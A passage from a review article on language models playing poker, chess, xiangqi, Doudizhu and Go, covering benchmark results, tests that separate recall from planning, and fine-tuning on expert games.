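| GPT-5.4, extra high effort | 17.8 | ±3.7 |
| GPT-5.3, high effort | 18.2 | ±3.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.8 | ±4.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2 | ±9.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 41.4 | ±12.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, no reasoning | 107.9 | ±9.1 |

GPT-5.3 lost money about a quarter as fast as a player who folds every hand. Its result is about 120 big blinds per hundred hands better than that of GPT-4, which is less than three years older. Both models played the same opponent through the same interface and were scored on the same scale, so the improvement is real. Some of it must come from reasoning, which GPT-4 did not have as a separate mode. Raising GPT-5.3's effort from high to extra high increased the cost from $288 to $1,041, but the difference in results was smaller than the uncertainty.

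Some of the remaining losses come from misreading cards. GPT-5.3 got its own hand wrong about 2% of the time, usually by confusing two cards of the same suit with two of different suits. This matters because two cards of one suit make a flush more likely. The error normally occurred before any shared cards were dealt, and the model then played the rest of the hand based on that mistake. GPT-4 sometimes got its cards completely wrong.

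According to Provost and colleagues, the models bet predictably because they look for the best action with the cards they hold and seldom consider which hands the opponent might have or what their own bets reveal. The program doesn't exploit such habits, so a skilled human could win money from GPT-5.3 faster than the 16 big blinds suggest.

These figures predate GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. The result closest in date to those models is Sol's win over Opus 5 in Game Arena's poker, which doesn't show how either model would do against a strong poker program.

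### Doudizhu and full-board Go

The available figures for Doudizhu are from 2025 tests by Wang, Bie and colleagues, in which DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o each won fewer than one game in five against a rule-based program. A model as good as the program would win about half its games if it played the landlord's side and the farmers' side equally often. DeepSeek-R1 reasons before each play and GPT-4o doesn't, but R1 had no visible advantage.

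Nobody seems to have published comparable results for 2026 models. The old figures probably understate how well these models play, since GPT-5.3 lost at poker about a quarter as fast as GPT-4o. But poker is only a rough guide to Doudizhu, which involves more decisions and requires the farmers to cooperate.

No general-purpose model without special training appears to have a published strength rating for Go on the full 19 by 19 board. Game Arena doesn't test full-board Go, although KataGo could score the models' moves. Chess ratings can't replace such a test, since Sol beat Opus 5 at chess but lost to it at every other board game.

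## Checking whether good moves come from recall or planning

A model may play a good move because the position, or a similar one, was in its training data. It may also have worked out what each candidate move leads to. A rating doesn't show whether a model is recalling or planning, and this matters because a decision agent will eventually meet a situation that nobody has written about. Researchers can't look up what a model has seen, so they vary the positions and watch how its play changes.

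In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) asked models for a single move in positions that ranged from very common to practically unique. In *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game*, Chai, Peng and Xiong (2026) presented XiangqiBench, a test in which models play out winning Chinese chess endgames against an engine.

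### Familiar, near and random positions

Pleiss and colleagues made 1,500 chess positions in three groups of 500. One group, the familiar positions, consists of openings that each occur at least 1,000 times in Lichess's database of more than 2.7 million master games, so a model has almost certainly read about them.

For the near group, a program played ten random legal moves for each side from the start of the game, and the researchers discarded any position already in the database. The remaining positions are new but still look like the early part of a game.

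For the random group, the program put the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares. It discarded any position that failed a validity check, ended the game or appeared in the database. Few of the remaining positions could arise in a game between people trying to win.

Each model received the position in FEN, without a list of legal moves, and had to return one move with a reason of at most three sentences. Stockfish measured each move's centipawn loss, which the researchers capped at 1,000. An illegal or unreadable move counted as 1,000, the same as a move that allowed checkmate. For comparison, Leela, with two seconds per move, made no illegal moves, and its average loss ranged from 4 to 54 centipawns across the groups.

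The five models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6, each at its lowest reasoning setting. GPT-5 also ran at moderate effort. Every model wrote its move in both UCI and SAN notation. The GPT rows below use scores for the UCI version, and the other two rows use scores for the SAN version. This choice shifts some figures by several points but doesn't change the pattern.

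| Model | Illegal moves (%): familiar | near | random | Average loss: familiar | near | random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8 | 82.4 | 95.8 | 648 | 893 | 989 |
| GPT-4o | 14.4 | 28.0 | 67.6 | 175 | 514 | 849 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0 | 21.0 | 65.0 | 56 | 441 | 838 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.4 | 9 | 70 | 287 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 0.2 | 8.2 | 51.6 | 14 | 207 | 729 |
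| Claude Opus 4.6, no extended thinking | 2.2 | 17.0 | 72.0 | 35 | 434 | 830 |

Almost every figure gets worse from left to right within its group of columns. Much of the rise in average loss comes from the penalty for illegal moves, which accounts for 676 of GPT-4o's 849 points in random positions. Pleiss and colleagues therefore also compared the models' legal moves alone with those of a player that picks legal moves at random. In familiar positions, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning lost 26 centipawns per legal move, about a quarter of the random player's loss. In random positions, none of the GPT models at its lowest setting beat the random player.

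In one random position, for example, White is in check, and the best move is to move the king out of check, as Leela did. GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning both suggested illegal moves that left the king in check. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 identified the check but responded with a knight capture that loses the game.

### What more reasoning buys

GPT-5's moderate setting cut its average loss by 77% in familiar positions, 85% in near ones and 65% in random ones. It also used more tokens when positions were less familiar, averaging about 3,400 per answer in familiar positions, 11,800 in near ones and 17,000 (roughly 50 pages) in random ones.

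Pleiss and colleagues conclude that reasoning mostly amplifies what a model remembers, since each 1,000 tokens cut the loss by 22.5% in familiar positions but only 3.8% in random ones. This comparison proves little, because a loss can't fall by more than 100%. To match the 22.5% rate over 17,000 tokens in random positions, GPT-5 would have had to cut its loss by about 380%.

The paper also reports that the average loss in random positions was about 16 times the loss in familiar ones with minimal reasoning, and about 25 times with moderate reasoning. But the ratio grew because the loss in familiar positions fell almost to zero. Measured in centipawns, play in random positions improved by far the most, and the gap in illegal moves between the two groups shrank from 62 percentage points to 12. A simpler reading is that reasoning let GPT-5 do much of what it couldn't do from memory, though it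 used many tokens and a gap remained.

Other evidence supports this reading for the rules and short calculations. *Can LLMs like ChatGPT Understand Chess?*, a chess blogger's Lichess post reviewing several studies, reports that GPT-5 with thinking switched on answered 97% of the rules questions in *ChessQA* correctly and found the best move in 77% of the short tactics. It chose the right evaluation of a position from five options only about 40% of the time.

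### The trend over three generations

GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 appeared over about two and a half years. Pleiss and colleagues measured how much lower each new model's average loss was than that of the model before it. The last column instead compares GPT-4o with GPT-5 at moderate reasoning, using the figures in the table above.

| Group | GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o | GPT-4o to GPT-5, minimal | GPT-4o to GPT-5, moderate |
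|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 71% | 70% | 95% |
| Near | 35% | 11% | 86% |
| Random | 9% | 6% | 66% |

With reasoning turned down, progress on unfamiliar positions was small and slowing. The researchers take this as a sign that refining current designs brings less and less improvement in handling new situations. However, the trend covers only two steps between model generations, and the minimal setting leaves out extended reasoning, the main change between GPT-4o and GPT-5. With reasoning included, the improvement on unfamiliar positions was much larger than in the previous generation. The experiment does support the narrower claim that models that answer almost at once rely heavily on positions like those they have seen, and that this was still true of newer models of this kind in 2025.

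### Are the random positions fair?

The strongest reason for doubt is that random positions differ from ordinary ones in more than familiarity. The player to move was in check in 54% of the random positions, compared with 0.4% of the familiar positions and 3.4% of the near ones. A player in check usually has only a few legal moves, so a move that looks natural is likely to be illegal. FEN doesn't mark check, so the model has to infer it from where the pieces are.

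GPT-5 with moderate reasoning made illegal moves in 21.9% of the random positions where it was in check and in 0.9% of the others. At that setting, it could apply the rules of piece movement to unfamiliar boards, but it sometimes failed to detect a threat to its king or find a legal way to answer it.

Pleiss and colleagues can answer part of this objection. The rules are the same in every position, so a player who has mastered them should also notice a check on an odd board. Even when the researchers left out all the checks, every model made illegal moves more often in random positions than in near ones. GPT-4o's rate rose from 32.7% in near positions to 51.7% in random ones. The near positions also help answer the objection, because they can be reached by legal moves and all the models at their lowest settings already did clearly worse there than in familiar openings.

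The researchers have a weaker defence of their results on the quality of legal moves. Random positions often leave one side ahead by a rook or more, so many of the centipawn losses come from games that are already decided. Near positions may also be harder than openings, because random moves leave pieces unprotected and make a wrong choice more damaging. The researchers concede that a person might also find weaker moves on a strange board, and they tested no people. On legality, they cite an experiment in which expert and novice players looked for a double check, with the pieces shown as the usual symbols or as letters. Letters slowed the players down, but their error rates stayed below 1%. Finding a legal move on a full random board is a much larger task.

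Some of the Claude moves counted as illegal were unfinished answers. The researchers limited its replies to 1,024 tokens, and it hit the limit in 200 of the 500 random positions because it began to reason in plain text, although the prompt asked for a short structured reply. Without those answers, its illegal-move rate was 54% instead of 72%. The remaining positions may have been easier, so 54% may be too low.

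### What other unfamiliar boards show

If the design of language models limited them to matching patterns, a network of the same design trained on chess should also fail on unfamiliar boards. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained one with 270 million parameters on about half a billion positions, each labelled with Stockfish's best move. They removed from the training data every position where a side had more pieces of one kind than it starts with, such as three white queens, and every position where a side had two bishops on squares of the same colour. They then tested the model on these kinds of positions.

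The model played a legal move in all the ordinary test positions, about 97% of the excluded ones and 90% of the boards crowded with up to 15 white knights. Its ability to choose good moves carried over to new boards much less well than its grasp of the rules. It matched Stockfish's first choice in 56% of the ordinary test positions, 30% of the excluded ones and 2% of the boards crowded with knights.

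Full games gave a similar result. In Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back row, the model dropped from third to fifth place in a tournament against five weak settings of Stockfish. In Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king, the model had no training and came last, but it still won 107 of 500 games.

This network chose its moves without written reasoning, so the failures of GPT-4o and GPT-5 on random boards are not an unavoidable limit of the design. They more likely reflect how little of a general-purpose model's training is about chess. Both kinds of model also had trouble with king safety, which depends on distant pieces. On the unusual puzzles, the only illegal moves that Mészáros and colleagues found were moves of pinned pieces, which expose the player's own king to attack.

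*Beyond Accuracy* tests whether models depend on familiar patterns by removing the pawns from a position and rotating it by half a turn, so that a piece on a1 goes to h8. Without pawns or castling, the rotated position is worth exactly as much as the unrotated one, so a model that evaluates the two very differently is reacting to where pieces usually stand. Castling rights break the symmetry in 223 of the 500 pairs, which is one reason the paper checks that the engine gives both versions about the same value. The blogger on Lichess reports that a rotation shifted GPT-5.1's evaluation by about 25 pawns with its thinking mode off.

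People also struggle with new positions. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (December 2025) contains 100 positions from games that began with six random moves per side and continued with Stockfish playing at a randomly chosen strength. Each has one best move, which the weakened Stockfish missed. At release, the best of the leading models solved fewer than 40%. Five people, most with tournament ratings between 1700 and 2400, each tried about 20 puzzles and solved between 40% and 75% of them.

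Pleiss and colleagues collected their last answers in March 2026, so their results don't cover the newest models. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, at high reasoning effort, play far better chess in the tests by Bhaskar and colleagues, but those games and positions start from well-known openings or come from human play. Nobody seems to have tested either model on the random boards.

### XiangqiBench: playing out a won position

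A model can pick the right move for the wrong reason, so XiangqiBench requires it to keep finding good moves while an opponent resists. Chai and colleagues took 119 positions from classical collections of xiangqi problems, in which Red moves first and can force checkmate. They confirmed nearly all of the wins with Pikafish, a xiangqi engine derived from Stockfish, and checked every position by hand. A typical position has 14 pieces and takes nine plies to reach checkmate, five of them by Red. In 106 positions, Black could force mate if it were Black's turn, so a slow move by Red can lose the game.

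The model plays Red and the engine plays Black. The model wins by checkmating Black or leaving Black without a legal move, which is a win in xiangqi. It fails if it gets checkmated, resigns, repeats illegal moves or hasn't won after 40 plies.

In the main setting, the model sees the board and its legal moves at every turn. It can also try out a line of up to eight plies on a copy of the board, but it has to supply Black's replies itself. The software checks only whether the moves are legal. A second setting withholds the board after the first message. Twelve models each attempted all 119 positions three times in each setting, for a total of 8,568 games.

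| Model | Attempts won (%) | Won at least once in three (%) | Won all three (%) | Attempts won, board withheld (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.1 | 38.7 | 5.9 | 14.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9.0 | 17.6 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 6.2 | 13.4 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.3 | 10.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.8 | 5.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Seven others | at most 0.8 | at most 2.5 | at most 0.8 | at most 0.6 |

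Pikafish could not load two of the positions, so a weaker rule-based program defended them. Those two produced 39 of the 178 wins in the main setting. Without them, the average win rate would fall from 4.2% to 3.3%.

### pass@k and pass^k

The middle columns of the table show pass@3 (at least one win in three attempts) and pass^3 (three wins in three). Pass@k suits programming, where a developer can generate several solutions, run the tests and keep one that works. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k because an agent gets only one attempt to help a customer, and it has to work.

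Suppose a model makes *n* attempts at a position and wins *c* of them. With C(*a*, *b*) for the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, the estimates for that position are

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

and the test reports their averages over all positions. If a model wins two of three attempts, there are three ways to pick a pair of attempts. Every pair contains a win, so pass@2 is 1. Only one pair consists of two wins, so pass^2 is 1/3. When *k* equals *n*, as in the table, pass@k is simply the share of positions won at least once and pass^k the share won every time.

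Gemini 3.1 Pro attempted each of 119 positions three times and won 79 of the 357 attempts (22.1%). It won at least once in 46 positions (38.7%) and all three times in seven (5.9%). If every attempt had the same 22.1% chance of winning, independent of the others, it would be expected to win at least once in 52.7% of positions (1 − 0.779³) and all three times in 1.1% (0.221³).

Gemini actually won fewer positions than that at least once, and won more positions than that every time. Its wins must therefore be partly concentrated on certain positions. If they were completely concentrated, so that Gemini always won the same 22.1% of positions and never won the rest, all three figures would be 22.1%.

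Gemini won 20 positions once, 19 twice and seven three times. This is close to what would happen on average if it had an even chance on each attempt at 53 of the positions and no chance at the other 66, which would give 20 positions won once, 20 twice and seven three times. Other mixtures of chances would fit too, but they also imply that Gemini often failed on a second try at positions it could win.

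A high pass@3 thus describes what a model can do with luck and several tries. A decision agent usually cannot retry, so the relevant figure is the 22.1% for first attempts. The pass^3 value is fragile here because it rests on seven positions. When Chai and colleagues drew only ten positions at random, Gemini's pass^3 was zero about half the time. Pass^3 is also an average, and *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) points out that pass^k can hide changes on individual tasks. An update could make an agent reliable on some tasks and unreliable on others while the average stays the same, so the study compares repeated runs task by task.

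### The right first move and a lost game

Across all 12 models, the first move matched the engine's choice in 26.1% of the attempts with the board visible, compared with 3.3% expected from picking a legal move at random. But the models won only 13.9% of the attempts that began with the engine's move (155 of 1,117), and 0.8% of those that began with any other move. Gemini found the engine's first move in 45.1% of its attempts, about twice as often as it won, and GPT-5.5 found it in 42.9%, nearly five times as often as it won.

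A test that scored only the first move would therefore make the models look much better than they are. The first move may also take little planning to find. The prompt specifies that a forcing sequence is needed, and the strongest models nearly always began with a check, Gemini 95.5% of the time. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, and roughly three of them give check. If the winning move is usually a check, picking a check at random would find it about a third of the time.

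In one position, Red can win in three moves: a horse move, a rook sacrifice and a final check by the cannon, which attacks by jumping over exactly one other piece. Qwen 3.7 Max tried out the whole line in advance, and the game followed it exactly. DeepSeek V4 Pro played the same horse move but then moved its rook elsewhere, wrongly stating that this gave check, and Black checkmated it on the next move.

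Models won much less often when the win took more moves. The average win rate was 11.1% for positions that need five plies, 6.1% for seven, 2.9% for nine and 1.8% for eleven. The rate fell by roughly half with each additional move Red had to find. This would be expected if a model has some chance of making a mistake at every move, although the longer problems may also have harder individual moves.

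### Simulated lines and the real defender

Models asked to try out lines of play 11,342 times. The software normally allowed one request per turn, so it accepted 6,749. Of the accepted lines, 32.3% contained an illegal move. The share of legal lines fell with length, from 96.3% for one ply to 47.6% for three or four plies and 37.4% for five to eight. Several xiangqi rules depend on neighbouring or distant pieces. For example, a piece next to a horse can block its move, and the two generals may not face each other on an open line. To apply these rules several plies ahead, a model has to update the whole board internally.

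Even when a line was legal, the model often mispredicted Black's reply. In 1,677 cases, a model tried a fully legal line that included a reply by Black and then played the line's first move in the real game. The engine's reply differed from the model's guess in 49.3% of them. This overstates the number of misjudgements, because Black may have had several equally good defences. But a forced win has to work against every defence, and a line with one guessed reply checks only one.

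Being able to try out lines with the tool still helped. Chai and colleagues reran Gemini and GPT-5.5 with and without it on about 20 positions that each model had already won at least once. Without the tool, Gemini's win rate dropped from 48.3% to 33.3% and GPT-5.5's from 39.7% to 25.4%. Only GPT-5.5's drop was statistically significant.

### Withholding the board

Hiding the board lowered every model's win rate, and the average fell from 4.15% to 1.82%. Illegal or missing moves ended 27.6% of the games, up from 2.7%. The models may have lost track of the pieces.

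However, the two settings also differed in their prompts. The hidden-board prompt described the standard opening position, although the first message then showed the actual endgame. Many models seem to have relied on the prompt's description, since 70.5% of the first-turn moves that the software rejected would have been legal at the start of an ordinary game.

The researchers therefore ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one component at a time. They gave Gemini and GPT-5.5 a single correct prompt, with or without the updated board and with or without the commands for inspecting the position and trying out lines. The table gives the percentage of attempts won. The last row shows the results for the same positions in the original test.

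| What the model had | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Board every turn, commands | 48.3 | 39.7 |
| Board every turn, no commands | 33.3 | 25.4 |
| Board once, commands | 35.0 | 34.9 |
| Board once, no commands | 41.7 | 38.1 |
| Original hidden-board setting | 20.0 | 9.5 |

With the correct prompt, hiding the board and removing the commands lowered Gemini's performance by 6.7 percentage points and GPT-5.5's by 1.6, and neither difference is distinguishable from zero. Most of the original drop for these two models came from the misleading prompt and other features of the setting. Both can apparently track 14 pieces through a few moves from memory. The ablation left out the ten weaker models, some of which may lose track of the position.

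Removing the commands lowered both models' scores when they were shown the board every turn, but not when they were shown it only once. Each percentage is based on about 60 attempts, so this pattern could be due to chance.

Because of a software error, the models in the original test were also told that no move gave check, even when one did. Correcting this in the ablation didn't visibly improve the results, but the original games can't show how the models would have played with the right information.

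### How far the models plan

Recall alone can't explain the best results in either study. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning found a legal move in all 500 near positions, none of which occurs in the master database, and its moves lost 70 centipawns on average. In XiangqiBench, Gemini and GPT-5.5 won more often when they could try out sequences of moves, which would make little difference if they were recalling solutions.

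The planning is short and unreliable, though. In 81 of the xiangqi positions, Black threatens checkmate on the next move. About 24% of the attempts at these positions ended after two plies because the model's first move did not stop the threat. The models had the board and the list of legal moves, and would have caught the mistake by looking one reply ahead, a check that minimax engines make by design but language models can skip.

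Neither study can fully separate the effect of a position being unfamiliar from the effect of it being difficult. Pleiss and colleagues suggest comparing common positions with rare but reachable ones that have the same material and the same number of legal moves. They also propose letting models choose from a list of legal moves, so that mistakes about the rules don't hide how well they choose.

XiangqiBench takes its positions from published collections, so a model may have seen some of the solutions in training, and Chai and colleagues can't tell which wins came from memory. New positions would remove that doubt, as Epoch AI's puzzles do for chess and TCG-Bench's private cards do for a card game.

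Both also lack human results. People rely on familiar patterns too, so without results from players on the same random boards and xiangqi endgames under a time limit, it's unclear how much of the models' decline is specific to language models.

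## Training a model on expert games

A language model that plays a game badly can learn from a program that plays it well. The engine plays thousands of games, and a script turns each decision into a question (the situation) and an answer (the engine's choice). Supervised fine-tuning then adjusts the model to make those answers more probable. With *N* pairs of a question *X* and an answer *Y*, training raises the average

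(1/*N*) × [log p(*Y*₁ | *X*₁) + … + log p(*Y*ₙ | *X*ₙ)]

where p(*Y* | *X*) is the probability that the model gives the answer after the question. Nobody has to label positions by hand. But the model learns to copy its teacher, mistakes included.

Wang, Li and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B, a 2023 model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, on expert games of Doudizhu and Go. The resulting models are called Mastermind-Dou and Mastermind-Go.

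### Doudizhu in three stages

In the Doudizhu training text, a hand is a list of integers, with 20 for the black joker and 30 for the red one. The plays come from three kinds of program: a rule-based one, one trained on game records, and DouZero. The mixture matters because Mastermind-Dou also has to predict the moves of opponents of different strengths.

The model first names a few promising plays. To create the examples for this stage, the researchers ran DouZero's network on every legal play, turned its estimates into probabilities and kept the top plays with a combined probability of 25%. If the filter works in the usual way, adding plays from most to least probable until it reaches the threshold, it keeps few plays. With ten legal plays, the top three always have a combined probability of at least 30%, so at most three are kept. With four or fewer, the top play alone has at least 25%,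 so it is the only one kept.

For each play on the shortlist, the model then uses an extra output layer to predict how the next two players will respond. Its input also includes samples of how the current opponents play. Finally, the model chooses a play based on the candidates and the predicted replies.

Suppose the landlord has the lead late in a game and holds a five, two nines and two twos (5 9 9 17 17). The unseen cards are a four and two jacks (4 11 11). One farmer holds two of them and the other holds one. The five possible leads are 5, 9, 9 9, 17 and 17 17.

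- *Shortlist.* With five legal plays, the filter keeps at most two. Say they are 9 9 and 5.
- *Replies.* For 9 9, the model might predict that both farmers pass. For 5, it might predict that the farmer with one card plays a jack and wins.
- *Choice.* The model writes that the next two players will pass if it plays 9 9, and that it will therefore play 9 9.

Leading 9 9 is right if the lone card is a jack, because nobody can beat the nines and the landlord follows with the twos and then the five. If the other farmer holds both jacks, 9 9 loses at once, while leading the five wins. If that farmer beats the five with a jack, they can no longer beat a pair of nines. If they pass to save the jacks, the landlord can play the nines one at a time. The lone card is a jack in two of the three possible deals, so 9 9 wins two times in three if the earlier play doesn't make any deal more likely than the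 others, whereas a landlord who could see both hands would win every time.

### Does the prompt reveal the opponents' hands?

Mastermind's prompt template gives the player's own cards and then "the opponents' handcards", which could mean a single pool of unseen cards, as in the example, or two separate hands.

The model probably sees the other two hands as one pool. Its card encoding builds on DouZero's, and Zha and colleagues designed DouZero's network to receive those hands as one combined set, along with the number of cards each player has left. Wang, Li and colleagues also attribute the model's weak predictions of replies to players not fully knowing their opponents' hands. However, they call the hidden information in Doudizhu "controllable" and point out that revealing the hands replaces gambling with a search for the best play.

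If the prompt contains the pool, the model gets only information that a careful player could work out by subtraction, and its games against DouZero are fair. If it contains the separate hands, the model could see its opponents' cards while DouZero could not. Its win rate would then overstate its skill, and the training would have taught it nothing about inferring hidden cards. One complete prompt with real cards in it would show which of the two the model received.

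### Mastermind's results at Doudizhu

The researchers measured how often the model's plays matched those in the expert data, then had it play 100 games as landlord against each kind of farmer. All figures are percentages.

| Player | Agreement with expert plays | Wins against rule-based farmers | Wins against DouZero farmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LLaMA-2-7B with examples in the prompt | 21 | 12 | 3 |
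| Mastermind-Dou, answer only | 78 | 78 | 33 |
| Mastermind-Dou, all three stages | 90 | 90 | 41 |
| DouZero | – | 90 | 43 |

LLaMA did poorly partly because it had trouble naming a legal play. When software replaced its answer with the most similar legal play, its agreement rose from 21% to 43%. The method also worked on Google's Gemma models, with agreement of 77% for the 2-billion-parameter version and 86% for the 7-billion-parameter version.

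DouZero wins 43% of its games as landlord against DouZero farmers, so Mastermind-Dou, at 41%, came close to its teacher. With 100 games each, a two-point gap is too small to tell which of them plays better. The gain from writing out the analysis is clearer against rule-based farmers (78% to 90%) than against DouZero (33% to 41%), where chance could explain it. The first two columns both contain 78 and 90 although they measure different things, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

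Mastermind-Dou never played as a farmer, so the results don't show whether it can cooperate with a partner.

Wang, Li and colleagues describe a deal that DouZero lost as landlord and Mastermind-Dou won by playing more aggressively. They take it as a sign that the model reasons strategically and doesn't just copy. One deal can't show that, because two players who choose differently will each win some deals that the other loses. Mastermind-Dou won no more games overall than DouZero did.

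### Go: boards, estimates and explanations

Mastermind-Go receives the board as text, with "#" for a black stone, "o" for a white one and a dot for an empty point. Rows are numbered and columns are lettered. The most recent stones also carry a number, as in "#(3)", which shows some of the move history that a plain drawing leaves out.

1. *Next board.* Given a board and a move, the model writes the board that results. This teaches the rules, especially captures, which can remove stones far from the move. There are 150,000 examples.
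2. *Evaluation.* KataGo played games against itself, once with its best moves and once with moves drawn at random from its better ones. At each position the researchers tried several candidate moves and had KataGo judge the results. The model learns to write who will own each point, then the lead in points, then the chance of winning. It counted territory badly, so the researchers gave it a function that does the counting.
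3. *Explanation.* The model learns from 1,503 positions paired with commentary from Go books, including the professional player Lee Sedol's notes on his own games.
4. *Decision.* The model combines all of this to choose a move.

The lead and the chance of winning are separate measures because the player who is ahead is not always more likely to win. In one of the paper's positions, Black has more territory, but White is slightly more likely to win because White's stones surround a black group.

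| Model | Next board fully correct | Average error in lead (points) | Average error in win chance (percentage points) | Similarity to book explanations (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0% | – | – | 0.28 |
| Trained on one task | 99.4% | 1.80 | 5.14 | 0.44 |
| Trained on all tasks | 96.1% | 1.74 | 4.49 | 0.43 |

A predicted board counts as correct only if all 361 points are right. But most moves change a single point, so a program that copied the board and added a stone would also score well. A separate score for moves that capture stones would be more informative. Small error rates also add up when a model looks ahead. If errors were independent, a model that wrote out a ten-ply line board by board would get the whole line right about 94% of the time with 99.4% accuracy per board, but only 67% of the time with 96.1%.

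There are no results for the fourth part. Wang, Li and colleagues found that teaching Go through supervised learning required too many resources, and they tested only these substitute tasks. Mastermind-Go played no games, so its playing strength is unknown.

### LoGos and later Go data

In *Mixing Expert Knowledge*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a language model, LoGos, to choose moves. It comes in versions with 7 and 32 billion parameters. They used the Go engine KataGo to analyse 10 million positions from games by professionals and top amateurs, then wrote up the results in a fixed format: whose turn it is, several candidate moves with likely continuations, a summary, and the chosen move with its win chance. They added 100,000 human commentaries to the training data, along with examples of reasoning in mathematics and programming.

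The test had 1,000 positions, and a move counted as correct if it was among the candidates KataGo listed. After supervised training, the models scored between 60% and 70%. Reinforcement learning raised that to 88.1% for the smaller model and 88.6% for the larger one. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 34.3%.

Both the expert examples and the analysis in them were necessary. Without the supervised stage, reinforcement learning scored below the 67.4% of a program that imitates beginners. When the examples gave only the next move, with no analysis, the 7-billion-parameter version stayed below 50%.

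LoGos received each game as a list of moves, and its accuracy fell as the list grew. Adding the current board as a grid of numbers largely solved this, and accuracy stayed high beyond 200 moves. This supports showing the model the board, as Mastermind did.

More commentary has also become available. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) uses about 10,000 reviews that strong Go players wrote of other players' games. About 69,000 positions remain after excluding reviewers below amateur dan level (roughly, strong club players), each with estimates from the Go engine KataGo.

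### Why imitation scores don't establish strategy

A model that matches DouZero's plays 90% of the time may still be much weaker than DouZero, because the agreement rate doesn't measure how bad the other 10% of its plays are. A Doudizhu player makes about 12 decisions per game, so if the disagreements are independent, the model matches DouZero on every decision in only about 28% of games.

A model can often match the expert's plays even when its analysis is bad. The wording of Mastermind-Dou's reasoning had a similarity of 0.98 out of 1 to the expert's, but the model predicted the opponents' replies correctly only 39% of the time. If its choice of play depended on those replies, wrong predictions should have led to wrong plays far more often. The model has probably learned which plays DouZero tends to make in such situations, and the reasoning stage may help for reasons other than predicting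 replies accurately.

An agreement rate of 40% would be poor at Doudizhu but impressive on the Go test in *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026). The test uses 2,000 positions from the middle of games between strong amateurs, leaving out positions where the result is already clear. The amateurs' own moves match KataGo's choice 39.5% of the time. KataGo's network without any search matches it 74.0% of the time, and a random legal move matches it 0.35% of the time.

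LoGos's 88.6% comes from a more lenient test, in which a program imitating beginners gets 67.4% and one imitating top amateurs and professionals gets 87.8%, so the range from beginner to professional covers only about 20 points. Ma and colleagues put a typical game at about 150 moves, half of them LoGos's, so it would choose a move outside KataGo's list eight or nine times a game. Better evidence than the benchmark comes from full games they had LoGos play against programs that imitate humans at various levels, from which they concluded that it plays about as well as professionals.

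Top amateurs then judged LoGos's answers and accepted 218 of 226 moves, but only 121 of those 218 came with a correct explanation. Another 37 came with a wrong one, and the rest came with ambiguous remarks such as "establishing strong positional influence", which suits almost any opening.

Chen, Deng and Paullada (2026), in *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente*, looked more closely at whether such a model reads the board. An atari is a move that leaves an enemy group with one empty neighbouring point, so that the next move can capture it. They built 1,000 pairs of positions that differ in the place of a single stone, so that the same move is an atari on one board and not on the other. They fine-tuned the smaller LoGos further on Go terms, win chances and commentary, then asked it to label the move on both boards.

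The model got both boards right in 14.6% of the pairs and labelled the move an atari on both in 58.1%. It seems to recognise the look of a group in danger without counting the empty points around it. Recognition also got worse with larger groups, falling from 69.8% for two stones to 58.0% for five or more. The result shows that a model derived from one with an excellent move score can miss a basic fact about the position. It doesn't show that LoGos itself fails this way, because Chen and colleagues tested only one model and their extra training may have caused some of the errors.

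The training objective partly explains this. *System Design for Maintaining Internal State Consistency in Long-Horizon Robotic Tabletop Games* (2026) notes that supervised fine-tuning gives every token equal weight. The token that names the move counts no more than one in a stock phrase, so a model can greatly reduce its training error by learning the template. In the same work, a model trained to copy a game-playing program surpassed the program only after it had also played against itself.

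### One model for eight card games

Wang, Bie and colleagues tested how well language models can learn eight card games by imitation. They trained each of three open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama3.1-8B and GLM4-9B) on one game at a time, then on all eight together. Each example gave the rules, the situation and the legal plays, and the model had to answer with a play in a fixed format. In Doudizhu, the prompt lists the other two players' cards together without showing who holds which, so the model gets no forbidden information.

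The expert games came from several sources. DouZero played 200,000 games of Doudizhu, and DanZero, a program trained by self-play, played 6,000 of GuanDan. The 7,000 mahjong games came from human experts on the Japanese site Tenhou. Simple rule-based programs played the Uno and gin rummy games, and small reinforcement-learning programs played the three kinds of poker. The single-game training sets had a million examples each for Doudizhu, GuanDan and mahjong and 400,000 for each of the others.

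The table gives the range of scores across the three models. Doudizhu and GuanDan scores are win rates in per cent, and the other scores are in points. The last column gives the best score among six larger models without game training, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1.

| Game | Test opponent | Before training | Trained on this game | Trained on all eight | Best larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
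| Doudizhu | rule-based | 9 to 16 | 72 to 82 | 85 to 88 | 35 |
| GuanDan | rule-based | 0 | 60 to 64 | 63 to 70 | 2 |
| Riichi mahjong | Mortal | 0.04 to 0.08 | 1.33 to 1.44 | 1.08 to 1.38 | 0.25 |
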